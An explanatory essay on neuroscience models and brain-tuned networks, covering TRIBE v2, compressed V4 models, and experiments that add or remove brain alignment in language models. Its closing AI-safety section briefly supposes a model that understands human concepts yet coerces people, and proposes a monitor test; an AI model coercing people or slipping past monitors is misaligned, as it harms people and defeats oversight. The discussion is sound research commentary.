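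The organisers of *Model-optimized stimuli*, a vision science symposium, warn that a model based only on simple artificial stimuli may not generalise to natural environments. But Bowers and colleagues quote two neuroscientists who consider natural images too complex and poorly understood for a well-controlled experiment. The Harvard images reduce both problems because they begin as photographs and change only in the direction that the encoding model specifies. The strangeness of the images probably doesn't explain the standard network's poor control, because the same neurons responded much as intended to the other network's versions of the same photographs.

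## Practical uses, and whether training on brain data improves models

The Harvard group used encoding models to design images, which only requires the models to predict correctly how neurons will respond. The fourth premise of the argument from prediction to human-like representation is that a network becomes a better model as it becomes more like the brain. Encoding models can be very useful even if this premise is false.

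### Forecasting the results of experiments

TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026, predicts fMRI responses to films, speech and text. Three pretrained networks with fixed weights process the video, sound and words. A transformer combines their activations and predicts the response at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface every second. This mapping is nonlinear and eight layers deep, so TRIBE v2's accuracy is poor evidence that the three pretrained networks represent films or speech as people do.

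Meta's team trained TRIBE v2 on 452 hours of brain recordings from 25 people, according to *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. The full dataset had more than 1,000 hours from 720 people, and the team used the other 695 people to test whether the model worked on newcomers. After further training on at most an hour of a new person's data, it predicted that person's responses two to four times as accurately as a linear model fitted to the same person from scratch. Accuracy also rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training data and had not levelled off. On such a curve, each doubling of the data adds about the same gain, so each further gain requires twice as much new scanning as the one before.

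The team then repeated some well-known experiments in simulation. When it fed TRIBE v2 pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, the predicted responses identified the areas that neuroscientists associate with each. Sentences produced a more left-sided response than lists of words, as they do in people. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the network a "digital twin" of human neural activity and says researchers can use it to test hypotheses without scanning people for every experiment.

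Neuroscientists already knew the results of all these experiments. That is the right place to start, but people will want to use the simulation where the results are unknown, and there it could be wrong without anyone noticing. The training films were full of faces and speech, so TRIBE v2 had plenty of opportunity to learn which brain areas respond to them. A laboratory could sensibly use it to choose the most promising 20 of 1,000 possible stimuli and then test those on people in a scanner. A wrong prediction would waste some scanner time, but it would do more harm if the laboratory published it as a finding.

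The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* lists limits that TRIBE v2's makers acknowledge. The network models the brain as a passive observer, leaves out smell, balance and touch, and is trained on a signal that follows neural activity slowly. The best model also depends on the task. *RABBiT* (2026) reports that a speech model adapted to brain recordings outperformed TRIBE v2 for people listening to stories, even in visual areas. The listeners saw no film, so TRIBE v2's video input had to be filled with zeros. Its makers had often left out one of the inputs during training, which should have prepared it for missing video, but it still learned mainly to combine all three inputs.

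### Smaller models of single neurons

TRIBE v2 is hard to inspect because it is so large. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a large model they could remove. They alternated between recording from neurons in macaque V4 and training a network on the responses, so that the model could guide the next recordings. The finished network had 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and beat competing models by more than 30 per cent, according to Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*.

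The team then compressed it from 60 million parameters into models with about 12,000 each, which predicted the neurons with comparable accuracy. Compression also worked well for V1 and IT. Most of the original parameters were therefore unnecessary for predicting any one neuron, but a model of a single V4 neuron doesn't have to recognise objects or do anything else the original network's features might be good for.

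The small models had similar filters in their early stages but combined them in different ways. Cowley and colleagues traced how one model neuron combined these filters to respond to dots, and derived a hypothesis about the circuit that makes real V4 neurons prefer dots. This would have been hard to do in a model with 60 million parameters. The hypothesis may be wrong, since a real neuron could detect dots by another route and still give the same responses. But it is specific enough for physiologists to test, and a prediction score alone would not have given them such a hypothesis.

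### Does prediction lead to explanation?

*Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others released or began building large models of human or mouse brains in 2026, and that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach. In November, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether such models will help explain the brain, and whether an explanation also requires a model of the body.

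Mineault wants to study where networks and brains fail to converge. On this view, a model that predicts half of a neuron's responses is useful partly because it shows which responses it can't predict. Those responses may reflect constraints peculiar to brains, which might also help explain why animals see so robustly. Prediction then has a clear role in explanation, but researchers still have to work out what the unpredicted half consists of.

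Brunton's own research gives a reason for caution. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. Signals from the fly's senses entered the worm's wiring, and a trained network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and the combination is biologically meaningless. The trained translator presumably accounted for much of the realism, as a flexible mapping can account for much of an encoding model's accuracy. The experiment shows that realistic output doesn't guarantee that a model's parts are right, but it can't show how often more sensible models mislead people, because Brunton and colleagues chose an absurd combination on purpose.

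The brain receives information only through sense organs and acts only through muscles. As The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* points out, the way an animal moves determines what it senses next. A network trained on data from people lying still in a scanner can't capture this loop. That probably matters less for studying how V4 detects dots than for studying how a monkey searches a tree for fruit.

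Serre and Pavlick discuss in *Neuron* a case where neither good prediction nor better brain alignment indicated a human-like process. Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in a wide range of psychology experiments, predicts new participants' choices better than classical cognitive models do, and its training also brought its activations closer to human fMRI. Critics then found that it could sometimes predict choices accurately without any description of the task, by relying on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. People can't make decisions that way, because they need to know what they are deciding about. Serre and Pavlick worry that neuroscientists will replace one black box with another. They recommend analyzing networks to find the computations inside them, and training them under constraints like those of evolution and development.

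*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that compression separates understanding from prediction. In its example, Newton's theory hardly improved on Ptolemy's predictions of the planets, but it covered orbits, falling apples and tides with one law. Cowley and colleagues' small models are a modest step towards this kind of compression, since each neuron still needs its own model with 12,000 parameters. The brain may not have a single law that covers all neurons.

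Some of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* advises both sides to define the term and to specify which part of the model is supposed to explain which part of the system. By that standard, Cowley and colleagues have a candidate explanation of a preference for dots. TRIBE v2 predicts well where the brain will respond to a film, but so far it does much less to explain why.

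### Training a network on brain recordings

To find out whether greater likeness to the brain improves a network, researchers change the network's brain alignment on purpose and see what else changes. The work described above doesn't answer this question. Comparing existing networks can't answer it either, because brain-like networks may also be larger or better trained.

In an ordinary encoding model, only the mapping learns from the brain data. To train the network itself, researchers attach a mapping that predicts the recordings and let the prediction errors adjust the network's own weights as well. They usually keep training the network on its original task so that it doesn't forget it. The quantity that training reduces is then a weighted sum:

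total loss = a × task loss + b × brain loss

For language models, the task loss measures how badly the network predicts words, and the brain loss can be the negative of the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. The weights a and b scale the two losses so that neither dominates. If the task loss is 3 and the correlation is 0.04, setting a to 0.1 and b to 10 gives weighted losses of similar size, 0.3 and −0.4.

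If a network does better on a test after training on brain recordings, the recordings may have helped, but so may the extra training on the text or pictures that went with them. A fair control gets the same extra training with the recordings shuffled, so that each brain response is paired with the wrong text or picture. Researchers also need to test on new people and new material. Even then, a gain might come from simple information in the recordings, such as the length of each word. Ruling this out requires another control, trained to predict word length and similar features instead of brain responses.

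Early results in vision were encouraging. Dapello and colleagues trained networks to match recordings from macaque IT. *How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design* (Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that these networks recognised objects more like primates do and were harder to fool with small, misleading changes to an image. Other groups got similar benefits less directly. Building known properties of V1 into a network's first stage made it more robust, and using statistics of V1 activity as a training signal improved object recognition.

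These results support the idea that brain data can help, but making networks more robust doesn't necessarily make them more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* tested nine adversarially trained networks and found them no closer to macaque V4 and IT than ordinary networks, although their representations had changed a great deal. The Harvard group found such networks better at controlling neurons, so whether they are more brain-like depends partly on how one measures similarity.

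Some neuroscientists doubt that the recordings are good enough yet for training networks. Tuckute and colleagues describe a 2022 conference session at which 35 audience members and ten panellists and speakers rated several opinions. The audience was more inclined to think that neuroscience was still in its "dark ages" and needed more basic exploration before anyone collected data for building networks. The alternative is to build general findings, such as the order of the visual areas, into networks and use the raw recordings only for testing. This also leaves more data for testing, since recordings used in training can't provide independent evidence of brain alignment.

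### Brain-tuned speech and language models

"Brain-tuning" is Toneva's name for training a model on brain recordings of people doing something natural, such as listening to an audiobook. She reports that brain-tuned models better predict new people's responses to new stories, and that the order of their layers matches the order of processing in the brain more closely. Her group had found a language model that predicted auditory cortex activity through word length, but she reports that word length does not fully explain the improvement from brain-tuning. The group also found in earlier work that brain-tuning a speech model improved its performance on tests of meaning.

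The models' success with new people and new stories makes it unlikely that they had only memorised one listener's quirks. It doesn't show that they had learned how the brain processes speech, because features that predict one person's auditory cortex will usually predict another's, whatever those features are. Toneva proposes to find out by examining the internals of the tuned models, and admits that she cannot yet name some of the features they have learned.

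In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva ran the opposite experiment, removing brain alignment from three small language models: BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. They used fMRI data from eight people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who had read 11 stories from a radio programme. Reading the chapter produced 1,211 scans per person over about 40 minutes.

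Their method trains two parts of the model against each other. A mapping learns to predict the brain responses from the network's activations, while the network learns to change its activations to make this harder. The brain loss uses the squared correlation because a correlation of −0.3 would otherwise count as successful removal, even though reversing the sign of the predictions would recover the information. The network keeps learning to predict words throughout. The control models were trained the same way, but with the brain scans in shuffled order.

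For BERT and the *Harry Potter* chapter, the procedure worked in six of the eight participants. In those six, brain alignment fell significantly below the control's while word prediction did not differ significantly. Merlin and Toneva then tested the models on more than 200 sets of linguistic problems. In one type of problem, a simple classifier has to judge from the network's activations whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical. These were the overall results for the models with reduced brain alignment, compared with the controls:

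| Model | *Harry Potter* chapter | Radio stories |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p < 0.01) |
| GPT-2 | Worse, but not significantly (p = 0.055) | Inconsistent |
| Llama | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |

GPT-2's results on the radio stories were inconsistent, as one would expect if brain alignment matters, because the procedure had also removed less of it there. When Merlin and Toneva averaged over all the models and datasets, performance fell most on grammar and meaning, but the difference was not significant for any single branch of linguistics.

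The size of the loss is harder to judge, because Merlin and Toneva measured how often one model significantly beat the other, not by how much. A model that won 60 sets of problems by half a percentage point each would have the same win rate as one that won them by 20 points. The result is still good evidence that the procedure did some damage.

### The brain signal or something else?

The shuffled control rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that any extra training on a chapter of *Harry Potter* would have had this effect. It doesn't rule out that the network did worse because it lost ordinary information about language. Shuffled scans bear no consistent relation to the text, so the control network had little to remove. The other network had to remove whatever helped to predict the real scans, and much of that is ordinary information about language. If some voxels respond differently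 to nouns and verbs, for example, the network has to blur the difference between them, and it will then do worse on tests of grammar. It would do just as badly if researchers had removed that difference using a dictionary's labels instead of brain scans.

The experiment shows that the information that predicts brain responses overlaps with the information that linguistic tests require. Merlin and Toneva's conclusion that brain alignment is crucial for linguistic competence goes further than this result. A stronger test would remove an equal amount of linguistic information that doesn't help predict brain responses. If the resulting network did better on the linguistic tests than the one that had lost its brain alignment, the information that predicts brain responses would be especially valuable.

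Merlin and Toneva also trained models to increase their brain alignment, and these beat the controls in every setting. But the two groups differed in both the scans and the training objective. The brain-tuned models learned to predict real scans, whereas the controls learned to make shuffled ones unpredictable, so some of the difference could come from harm to the controls. The GPT-2 results on *Harry Potter* are consistent with this. Brain-tuning raised alignment significantly above the control's in only two of eight participants, yet the tuned models outperformed the controls much more reliably on the linguistic tests (p < 0.001). A network trained to predict shuffled scans would be a better control, because only the scans would differ.

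The comparison with the original models avoids this problem, but it showed less consistent gains. The brain-tuned models did better in most settings, and the originals did better in some. BERT improved significantly after brain-tuning on the radio stories (p < 0.05), mainly in grammar. After brain-tuning on the *Harry Potter* chapter, it did not improve significantly in any branch of linguistics. The original models had no extra training on the stories, so the gains can't be attributed to the brain data alone.

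Larger effects might need far more data. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training general-purpose models directly on brain recordings, arguing that people's brains produce everything they write and say. With unlimited recordings, one could in principle reconstruct any text in a model's training data, along with much that its writer never wrote down. The paper calls this limiting case unrealistic. Forty minutes of scans, taken every two seconds, contain very little information compared with the text a language model learns from. To be worth the cost, brain data would have to supply something that text lacks.

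### The case for AI safety

Some researchers think training on brain data could make models safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that humans are an attractive model for AI because they are the only known agents with general intelligence. People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore the world without coming to much harm, and understand what others mean as well as what they literally say. If these abilities depend on how the brain represents the world, a network trained to represent it in a similar way might acquire some of them.

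One part of this case concerns robustness. An AI system that misreads a road sign because of a few stickers is dangerous even if its goals are good, and Dapello and colleagues' results suggest that brain data can reduce such mistakes. But brain data may not add much to existing methods. A 2022 paper is titled *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. If so, a network that copied the responses of IT neurons perfectly would be about as easy to mislead, neuron for neuron, as one trained on images altered to fool it. People's greater robustness would have to come from something else, such as how the brain combines signals from many neurons or takes a second look.

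The other part concerns concepts such as harm and consent, which people rely on when they instruct and monitor AI systems. If brain-tuning brought a network's concepts closer to human ones, instructions might carry over better to unfamiliar cases, and monitors might work better too. This is plausible, but the brain-tuning studies so far have measured simpler things: how well networks predict brain responses, and how well they perform on tests of speech understanding, grammar and word meaning. A network can correctly classify "consent" as a noun close in meaning to "permission" and still apply the concept to different cases than most people would.

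Giving a network human-like concepts would also not determine its goals. A confidence trickster understands trust very well and uses that understanding to rob people. Brain recordings of people listening to stories contain some information about how they process words, but very little about what they would do with power over others. There is no particular reason to expect a network that learns to predict these recordings to adopt the listeners' aims, and not all of those aims would be worth adopting.

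Researchers could test the claim about concepts by training the same kind of monitor on three versions of a language model (the original, one tuned on brain recordings and one tuned on shuffled recordings) to detect, say, descriptions of coercion. If the monitor for the brain-tuned version made fewer mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of coercion than the other two, brain data would have made that concept easier to find. Researchers would still have to test the model's behavior to learn whether it was any less likely to coerce people.
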